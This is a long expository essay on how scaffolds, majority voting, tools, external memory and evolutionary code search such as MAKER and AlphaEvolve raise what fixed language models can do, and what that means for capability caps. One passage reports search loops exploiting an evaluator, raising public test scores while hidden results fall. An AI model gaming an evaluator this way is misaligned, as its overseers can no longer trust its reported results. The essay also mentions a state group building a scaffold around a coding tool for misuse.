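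The method trains three rules. The first learns from ordinary examples. The second learns from a selection on which the first is right exactly half the time, so it has to learn something the first missed. The third learns only from examples on which the other two disagree, and the final answer is the majority vote of the three. If each rule is wrong on at most a fraction α of its own examples, the majority vote is wrong on at most 3α² − 2α³ of all cases.

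This is the same expression as von Neumann's, but Schapire did not need to assume that errors are independent, because his method selects examples so that the rules err in different places. If the starting rules are wrong 40% of the time, one round reduces the error to 35.2%. Five rounds, each combining three results of the previous round, reduce it to 2.8% using 243 rules. In *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, Freund (1990) later gave a version that combines as few rules as possible. These methods are now called boosting.

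The theorem has two demanding conditions. Training requires a supply of correctly labeled examples, and the weak learner must beat guessing on every selection of them, including one made up entirely of cases that earlier rules got wrong. Running a thousand copies of a fixed model does not by itself meet either condition. The improvement comes mostly from how the rules are selected. Mehta, in the university lecture *Boosting*, quotes Schapire and Freund's description of the result as "a very smart committee of grossly incompetent but carefully selected members".

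### The million-step experiment

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of step-by-step voting with language models. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had reliably solved the puzzle only with up to five or six disks, which requires at most 63 moves.

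Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without extended reasoning. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure to follow. The procedure was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the next call received both but no other information about earlier moves.

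For each move, the scaffold kept sampling answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes against a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

GPT-4.1-mini got 0.22% of moves wrong in a preliminary test. On its own, it would complete the puzzle about once in 10^1003 attempts. According to the formula, a lead of two votes per move gives a 0.6% chance of completing it and a lead of three gives 98.9%, so Meyerson and colleagues chose three. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each piece, because two answers then count as the same vote only if every move in them matches.

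The scaffold also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, and sampled again. Roughly 10% of answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread the rules early and then argued in circles until it ran out of space. Discarding such answers hardly changed the average error rate, since there were few of them, but it removed many of the cases in which the first two votes on a move were both wrong. Those cases were more common than independent errors would explain.

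The run finished without a wrong move, though one move needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and tried to move disk 13 onto that peg. Those answers gave the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the scaffold counted them as different answers. This split the wrong votes and helped the right answer take the lead.

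Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues projected what it would cost with various models to reach a 95% chance of success.

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 votes | $3,500 |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model | 0.18% | 3 votes | $9,400 |
| gpt-oss-20B, an open model | 3.6% | 6 votes | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 votes | $71,200 |
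| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 votes | $41,900 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, an open model | 100% | no lead is enough | none |

They chose GPT-4.1-mini over the cheaper open model because its provider's service was more reliable. The last row is as important as the first, because voting can make a fairly reliable step almost perfectly reliable but can't fix a step that the model always gets wrong.

In the terms used for ceilings, the run is new reach, because one unaided copy would not have produced it in any practical number of attempts. It extended the length of the work rather than its difficulty. An examiner who measured how many steps a bare model can complete would have learned very little about how many this system could.

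A small trial could not have guaranteed the result either. In two test runs over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. This is encouraging, but it would be unsurprising even if the model had a shared error on one move in 5,000, and a million-step run would almost certainly fail at that rate.

### Who supplied the steps

People had arguably done the hard part before the run began. The prompt contained a complete procedure and the scaffold fixed the size of each step, so the model only had to apply two rules a million times. A short computer program can solve the same puzzle almost instantly.

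Meyerson and colleagues concede that a program could produce the solution, but say their aim was to test execution, which means carrying out a strategy, separately from insight, which means coming up with one. They therefore supplied the strategy, and they also barred the model from using tools. They say that language models asked for a strategy most often suggest the same one. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, also describes the achievement as the execution of "a known plan" and names creative reasoning as the next step.

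That is a good defence of the experiment, but it limits the conclusions we can draw from it. Meyerson and colleagues did try a version in which the agents found the steps themselves. One agent split a problem into two simpler ones and proposed a way to combine the answers, other agents voted among several such proposals, and the process repeated on the smaller problems. The system solved every multiplication problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication suited this method, in which more votes improved the score. But many textbooks teach long multiplication, so the model may have recalled how to divide the problem into steps rather than discovered it.

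*LEAD* (2026) tested a less regular puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two blocks of n pieces along a line by sliding and jumping them. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 20 pieces on each side need only 440. Voting on single moves worked for Hanoi but failed here on a few hard steps, where the model kept making the same mistake and more votes did not help. Looking several moves ahead worked better. The prompt again contained the optimal strategy, so voting failed even though the model only had to carry it out, on a puzzle thousands of times shorter than the one MAKER solved.

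### Whether any task can be cut finely enough

Meyerson and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their result. They suggest that current models already have almost enough raw intelligence to be the parts of a superintelligent system. They also suggest that building one from small, closely restricted agents would be safer than training ever larger models. If they are right, capping each model would do little to limit what a system of them could do.

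One version of the argument is true but useless. Meyerson and colleagues point out that everything a large model does consists of simple arithmetic on a chip. A small model could do each piece of that arithmetic with enough votes. But the list of operations would include the large model's weights, so someone would have to train the large model first. The process would also cost about $7 billion per token at MAKER's projected price per step, because a network with a trillion parameters performs roughly two trillion operations for each token.

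Splitting a task this way is useful only if the task divides into small steps, someone can work out how to divide it, each step can be checked, and the copies of the model do not make the same errors. Many real tasks fail at least one of these conditions.

A task divides well if each worker can pass on everything the next one needs. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) gives an easy case from ALFWorld, a simulated household. One agent looks for an egg and reports that it found one on countertop 1, and a second agent fetches it. That one-line report includes almost everything useful. Working out the culprit in a detective novel is harder to divide among agents who each read one chapter. A remark about a window in chapter 3 may matter only because of something in chapter 30, so the agent with chapter 3 has no reason to pass it on. Rereading helps only once one of the agents knows what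 to look for. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that splitting offers little advantage on tightly coupled tasks, and that adding agents or further levels of splitting does not reliably help. Kim and colleagues' teams of agents likewise did worst on sequential planning.

Other tasks can be split into checkable steps, but nobody knows the steps in advance. Any formal proof is a list of small steps that a program can check one at a time. Fermat's Last Theorem had such a proof all along, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find one. Dividing the proof into smaller steps would not have helped them, because they did not yet have a proof to divide. Whether many ordinary workers could find the right steps by searching is a separate question about insight.

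Checking is hardest when the result of a step appears only much later. A company choosing which of two drugs to take into a ten-year trial cannot test that choice when it makes it. Even when the record of a task is complete, models are poor at finding where it went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test called TRAIL in which the best model located only 11% of the errors. MAKER also had no independent check on its moves. It relied on agreement among repeated samples, which is a good substitute only when the most common answer is right. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical study of agents that verify one another's claims, calls MAKER's resemblance to its own theory "structural rather than mechanism-level" because repeated random samples are not definite checks.

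Shared errors are the problem that developers most easily overlook. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes step-by-step voting for business tasks, assumes that errors are independent because each call uses a different random seed. A new seed changes which answer the model picks, but not what the model has learned. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If a legal task depended on ten such questions, and errors were independent across questions, the majority vote would get all ten right about 18% of the time, compared with about 37% for the best model alone.

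## Tools, retrieval, code execution and outside checkers

A resource outside the model can supply a fact that no copy of the model learned, which voting among copies cannot do. For example, if every copy gets an article of Colombian law wrong, retrieval can supply the text. An external memory carries results from one call to the next, code execution performs exact calculations, and a checker identifies a right answer when the model produces one.

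### What each resource adds

Retrieval and memory help where models have been weakest. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, got nine points for general knowledge but only four for recalling it fluently and accurately, and none for storing new long-term memories. A search tool makes up for much of the poor recall, but it can't supply anything nobody has written down, and the model still has to search for the right passage and apply it correctly.

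The zero for storage arises because developers mostly leave a model's weights alone after training. Goemans and colleagues explain that they do this because learning new tasks often erases older skills. An agent therefore loses what it has worked out when a session ends, unless the scaffold saves it. A common substitute is to keep everything in one very long prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A searchable file of notes takes less compute, but it depends on the model writing down the right things, and a wrong note can mislead every later call.

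Code execution removes small errors. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit multiplications, so a model that got each one right 99.9% of the time would get them all right in only 67% of attempts. With a code interpreter, the model only has to write one line correctly.

A checker is useful because many answers are much easier to recognise than to find. Nobody knows a fast way to find the prime factors of a very large number on an ordinary computer, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. As with repeated sampling, the model still has to propose the right answer at some point.

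### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a series of layers, each of which processes the whole text in parallel. The number of layers stays the same however long the question is, which makes transformers bad at long chains of steps where each step depends on the one before.

Finding the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps (second with fourth, first with second, and so on) seems to require working through the list. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth with a reasonable number of gates, which can take majority votes. If a widely believed conjecture is right, the cups problem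 lies outside TC⁰. Such a model might manage short lists, but at some length it would fail whatever its weights were.

Merrill and Sabharwal then analyzed transformers that can write intermediate text, or "chain of thought", before answering. Each new token gives the transformer another pass through its layers and a place to store a result. The table shows how the transformer's power grows with the number of tokens, for an input of length n. Each "cannot" in the table depends on a standard conjecture.

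| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot follow the cups through every list |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with a tiny working memory, proportional to log n | Cannot always tell whether one-way streets lead from A to B |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, and somewhat more | Can follow the cups |
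| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time | Can solve systems of linear equations |

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is a simplified computer in which a controller with a fixed set of states reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. The proof shows that some setting of the weights can do this, but training may not find it. It also assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual transformer design.

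A ceiling based on a test that demands immediate answers would understate what the same model can do with room to write. But computing by writing is slow. At 100 tokens a second and one step per token, a calculation of a billion steps would take nearly four months. An ordinary processor does a billion simple steps in about a second, so a code interpreter makes many calculations practical that the model could otherwise do only in theory.

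### A fixed model with unlimited memory

A model that reads prompts of limited length and keeps nothing between calls has only finitely many states, which restricts what it can compute. Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that an external memory removes this restriction without changing the weights. He used Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and a memory that stores text under names.

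In each cycle, the scaffold fetches a prompt from the memory, fills in any stored values the prompt refers to and sends it to the model. The model's reply specifies what to store and which prompt to fetch next. Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this cycle copy one step of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program that any computer can run. His machine has 15 states and two symbols, which makes 30 combinations. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 distinct cases. He set the model to give the same reply to the same prompt every time, ran all 29 prompts and found every reply correct. Since each cycle copies one step exactly, repeating the cycle copies the whole computation, however long it is.

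Schuurmans kept the software around the model very simple so that the software could not be universal by itself. A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), still treats the proof's reliance on that software as a weakness and argues that language models are universal without any external memory.

Neither result guarantees much in practice. The 2023 proof needs unlimited memory and a call to a huge model for every tiny step. The behaviour was also brittle, as some other models failed and Schuurmans could not get reliable replies to instructions like "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". More importantly, a universal computer can run any program it is given but does not find the program. In principle it could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but no computer could finish that search. The model also does very little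 in the proof, since a lookup table with 29 entries could replace it. Almost any computer is universal if it has enough memory, which is another reason to define a ceiling by what a system can do within a budget.

### Searching for programs

Composite systems get some of their largest gains by combining code execution with a checker in a loop. A model proposes a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores it, and the best programs go into later prompts for the model to improve. *MILP-Evo* (2026), which applies the method to software for optimisation problems, describes the common pattern as separating "proposal from evaluation".

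AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, is the best-known example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *AlphaEvolve*. A person supplies a starting program with the editable parts marked and an evaluation function that gives each candidate program one or more scores. The scaffold draws a "parent" program and a few other past attempts from a database and shows them to a language model with their scores. The model suggests edits to the parent. The scaffold applies them, runs the evaluator, stores the new program and then repeats the cycle. The database keeps a varied set of good programs as well as the best one, so that the search does not get stuck on a single idea.

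In AlphaEvolve, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash made many of the proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro made occasional better ones. Their weights never changed. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), on a problem about grids of ones and zeros, contrasts this approach with methods that retrain the model on the problem it is trying to solve. Unlike retraining, AlphaEvolve's search produces no new model for an examiner to test.

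Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were small.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed for two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 | 48 |
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
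| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a unit square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

The matrix result is the most famous. The school method needs 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. For 56 years nobody had found a method that needed fewer, worked for complex numbers and could be reused on larger matrices. Google has also used some of AlphaEvolve's programs. One assigns jobs to machines in its data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

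If a cap had been set at the best human result for multiplying 4×4 matrices, it would have been 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs fewer than 49, using models that were generally well below the level of expert mathematicians.

### How a loop passes what one attempt can do

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's redesign of the matrix search took 15 successive changes to the program. Suppose each change had a 1% chance of appearing in any given attempt. A model that had to make all 15 at once would need about 10³⁰ attempts, while a loop that keeps each useful change as it appears would need about 1,500. The loop has this advantage only if each change raises the score by itself. If the score improves only when all 15 are present, the evaluator's scores can't guide the search, which again needs about 10³⁰ attempts.

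Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. On the matrix problems, results got worse when the model always started from the original program, when the prompts lacked background information, when the model could edit only one part of the program, and when a small model did all the work. On the sphere problem, they tested only the first two changes, and each again made results worse. Always starting from the original program is close to plain repeated sampling, so its worse results suggest, but don't prove, that the loop can find solutions repeated sampling can't. More samples might have closed the gap.

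Later work suggests that the evolutionary part contributes less than it first appeared to. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. The first method asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a smaller budget.

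These two simple methods can do well without building on the best programs because the programs often run their own searches. In many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best arrangement found so far. The model wrote the search method, and the computer tried the arrangements. Repeated sampling is not always enough, though. On the sphere problem, neither simple method got beyond 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593.

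In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four such systems. The most common type of edit was changing numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage of programs. They also took programs from the middle of 15 mathematical runs and tuned their settings with a conventional optimisation method, using only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of the 15 runs, the tuned program equalled or beat the best one from the whole run. Ordinary software could therefore have made much of the later progress in these runs.

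Systems from the past year have continued to set records with simpler or cheaper designs. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In *ImprovEvolve*, by Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), the model wrote three small routines that create a first solution, improve it and perturb it, and ordinary software applied them repeatedly. This produced new best packings for 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons inside a larger one, and for three more sizes after an expert adjusted the code. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten records for $28 in total. The system is a single script that makes one model call per round, keeps no database of past programs and starts from a conventional optimisation program. An independent program verifies the results.

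### Why the evaluator has to be cheap and exact

A loop that tests 1,500 candidates one after another takes 25 minutes if each test lasts a second, but almost 29 years if each lasts a week. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per candidate because it needs only thousands of candidates and can split each test among many machines. Novikov and colleagues say its main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which excludes most research that depends on physical experiments.

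*Janus* (2026) describes a way to search with few real tests. A language model writes quick substitute evaluators, and the scaffold uses the real results so far to adjust them and decide which to keep. This reduces the resources the search needs but makes it less exact, because a substitute can be wrong about candidates unlike any already tested.

An exact evaluator matters even more in a loop than in simple resampling, because a search that tries thousands of programs will tend to find whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards, and later programs build on it. Pelleriti and colleagues saw this on programming contest problems, where the systems could see scores on public tests but not on the hidden tests that decide the contest. Two of the four systems did worse on the hidden tests for at least 30% of their problems, despite better public scores. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose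 while its hidden result fell by 1,610 rating points.

Novikov and colleagues took precautions against such errors. In the matrix search, the evaluator rounded every number to a whole or half number before checking the method, so that a nearly correct answer could not pass. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for running language models, the evaluator tested each version on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* sets the same standard for AI mathematics in general, requiring a computer or an expert to confirm each proof.

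These requirements limit how far the method can raise a system above its model. Packing, algorithm design and formal proof have exact tests that are easy to run. A loop of this kind gives a capped model much less help with business strategy and diplomacy, which lack such tests.

### Whose capability is it?

Goemans and colleagues observed that better models get more from elaborate scaffolds, so we may not be able to cleanly separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. It still helps to ask what would happen if something trivial replaced one part of the system.

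If a model solves a word problem with a calculator, most people would credit the solution to the model and the arithmetic to the calculator. Without the calculator, the model would make mistakes on long calculations but could still choose which numbers to multiply, whereas someone pressing the calculator's keys at random would get only meaningless results. People treat a human accountant the same way, and nobody considers an accountant superhuman for multiplying large numbers on a machine. Anyone who sets a cap at the level of a skilled human has to specify which tools that human can use.

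In a second case, a random generator works with a perfect checker. They can solve any problem whose answer the checker recognises, if they run for long enough. But guessing a password of 20 random letters at a billion guesses a second would take about 300 billion years on average. The checker determines which problems the pair could solve in principle, but a better generator can reach the answers in far fewer guesses. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model calls where FunSearch, its predecessor at Google DeepMind, used millions, although AlphaEvolve also has better prompts and longer tests.

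Suppose a weak model passes every chess position to a chess engine and plays the engine's move. The model would beat any human player, but a script of a few lines could do the same, so the skill belongs entirely to the engine. The weak model might still matter if it could choose among hundreds of specialised programs for a user who did not know they existed. It would add no skill at chess, protein design or code-breaking, but it would give many more people access to those skills.

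At least four things contributed to AlphaEvolve's results: models proposed the edits, conventional software did much of the searching, the evaluator selected the best candidates, and people set the problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the mathematical problems and advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Gideoni and colleagues measured how much this kind of work can matter on the uncertainty inequality, a problem for which AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, all three of their methods reached 0.3482, so restating it helped far more than any choice of search method. *Mathematical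 exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which Gómez-Serrano and Tao wrote with two colleagues, reports similar experience from 67 problems, where a good formulation or a hint about a theorem could decide whether the search succeeded.

Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next generation of models on what AlphaEvolve finds, which would give those models some of the capability that now comes from the system as a whole.

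### Masked gaps and dangerous wholes

Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when an AI system uses a strength to cover a weakness. They count both retrieval and very long prompts as contortions because these make up for missing memory without providing it. In their view, retrieval finds facts in a database but does not let the system learn from experience, so people who mistake it for real memory will misjudge how close AI is to human-level generality.

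*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) separates contortions from genuine "compensation". Notebooks, calculators and search engines make people more capable. The paper distinguishes this from contortion because people can carry such skills from one setting to another and still function, though less efficiently, when a tool breaks. By its standard, an AI system's retrieval would be genuine compensation if the system's abilities stayed stable when the database was noisy or partly unavailable. An examiner could test this by deliberately damaging the tools and measuring the change in scores.

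The distinction matters less to someone worried about harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, argues that policy should depend on whether AI systems have specific abilities (sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully automated AI research) rather than on whether they count as generally intelligent. This is consistent with his work on contortions in *A Definition of AGI*, which also allows that an AI able to engineer a pandemic could arrive before general intelligence. Goemans and colleagues give a case from autumn 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for misuse. They concede that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do. But a scaffold that does extend it can spread freely once people know how to build it.

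Brittleness is weak protection against this kind of misuse. A system too unreliable for a hospital could still be useful to an attacker who can try again and may need it to work only once. If a cap is meant to prevent harm, the capability that matters is that of the whole system, regardless of which part provides it.

The model's own profile is still useful because it shows which additions could raise the system most. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might come from an add-on module that keeps adjusting a model's weights as the model gains experience. By their scoring, a module that worked perfectly would have raised GPT-5 from 57 points to 67 even if none of its other abilities improved.

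## How much a scaffold adds when the model is fixed

Researchers measure what a scaffold adds by keeping the model's weights fixed, changing the software around them and comparing the scores. Some of the largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the test's standard scaffold and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, gave these figures in a statement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Comparisons of coding scaffolds usually find differences of only a few points. The gain seems to depend mostly on how much the weaker scaffold limited the model.

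### What changed on ARC-AGI-3

Each game comes without instructions. The player has to try actions to learn what they do, infer the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed, so a player who wins with extra actions loses points.

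ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two scaffolds, which ARC Prize used on GPT-6.2's predecessor. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The adapted one, the Provider Adapter, uses the features a model's developer built for long tasks. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. It adds no tools and no information about the games.

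OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these features matter. In July, the official scaffold threw away the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

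GPT-6 Astra gained even more on ARC Prize's semi-private games, which the organisation does not publish. The table shows its scores at each reasoning level ARC Prize set.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
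| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapted scaffold cost less at every setting, so extra computing does not explain the gain. Retained reasoning may not explain all of it either, because the score still rose by more than 60 points with reasoning set to "none", when the model should have had little or no reasoning to retain.

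If a cap had been set at 50% on this test, close to the average person's score, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort would have scored well under it with the standard scaffold and far over it with the adapted one. This looks like elicitation, since the adapted scaffold mostly just stops discarding the model's own work. Testing with only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize at first defended leaving out such features, saying that official scores omit provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes results from both scaffolds and labels them separately. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize gives models no tools, such as code execution, unless it declares them. It tested GPT-6 Astra in a third scaffold that let the model run code, and the model wrote its own maze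 solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

### Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2

Anyone can build a scaffold and submit its results to ARC Prize's community leaderboard, but the organisation does not normally verify them. It selects a few exceptional open-source systems and runs them itself on semi-private tasks, spending at most $10,000 on each. On the older ARC-AGI-2, it accepts the resulting score only if that score is within three percentage points of the system's score on the public tasks, which guards against scaffolds tuned to those tasks.

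The start-up Poetiq passed this check in December 2025. In each ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. At least two people without special training solved each task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Poetiq's scaffold asked a model for a solution, often a program, tested it on the examples and sent the errors back for another attempt. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% with the scaffold and 31% without it. The scaffold put Gemini 3 Pro well ahead of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best score of any commercial model on ARC Prize's verified list, at 37.6%.

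Poetiq's system cost about $31 per task, though, almost 40 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro alone. Part of the gain therefore came from paying for more attempts, but the verified scores don't show how much.

### Measuring gains in training compute

A gain of 23 points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 10 on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit called "compute-equivalent gain". It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

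Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute raises the score on a test by 8 points, and a scaffold raises it by 12. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 10^(12/8), or about 32. On a test where ten times the compute adds only 4 points, the same 12-point gain would be equivalent to 1,000 times the compute. A scaffold's compute-equivalent gain therefore varies across tests, and depends heavily on how much additional compute raises the score on each one.

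Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results for prompting, tools, scaffolds, choosing among answers and training on extra data. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. LATS, a scaffold that searches through a tree of possible actions, helped about as much as a tenfold increase. These estimates come from other people's experiments on models that are now several generations old. They are still relevant to caps on training compute, because one good technique could offset most of the effect of a cap that held training runs to a fifth of their planned size.

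Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for newer evidence in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models, each run in several scaffolds. In the strongest cases, moving from a general-purpose scaffold to one built for the test gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They compare this with two years of ordinary progress, because the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. But the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their tests, and nearly all of the comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, so a better baseline would shrink the gains.

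### Comparisons of coding scaffolds

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete about half the time. Critics suspected that models would do better in commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex than in METR's simple scaffolds, because companies have put far more work into those products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models.

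For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a bare agent loop. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, in which several calls to the model propose actions and others rate them. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result. Claude Code and Codex may do better in normal use, where a person often checks the agent's work.

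This test could have missed a moderate difference. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's measurements, points out that the margins of error overlap even for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is clearly better.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, accounted for this noise by running the same model in the same scaffold more than once. They tested seven models on real software repairs, using Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest repairs, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run in the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 repairs, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

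Some pairings of scaffold and model did matter. OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard repairs with one DeepSeek model, but trailed both other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set with one Qwen model. The Qwen deficit coincided with replies that hit a length limit, which OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, similarly found no average advantage for scaffolds that companies build for their own models. On 80 private coding tasks, Anthropic's scaffold scored 1.25 points below a neutral one with Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's scored 1.25 points above it with GPT-5.5. Both differences are far smaller than the margin of error.

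Studies that report large gaps often include a scaffold that handicaps the model. In one that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the test with minimal code and 73.4% when they connected it fully. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes another, in which managing the prompt better raised the number of solved repairs from 43 to 72 out of 169, but the model had unusually little space for its prompts. The ARC-AGI-3 result fits this pattern, since a scaffold that makes the model forget leaves a lot of room for improvement.

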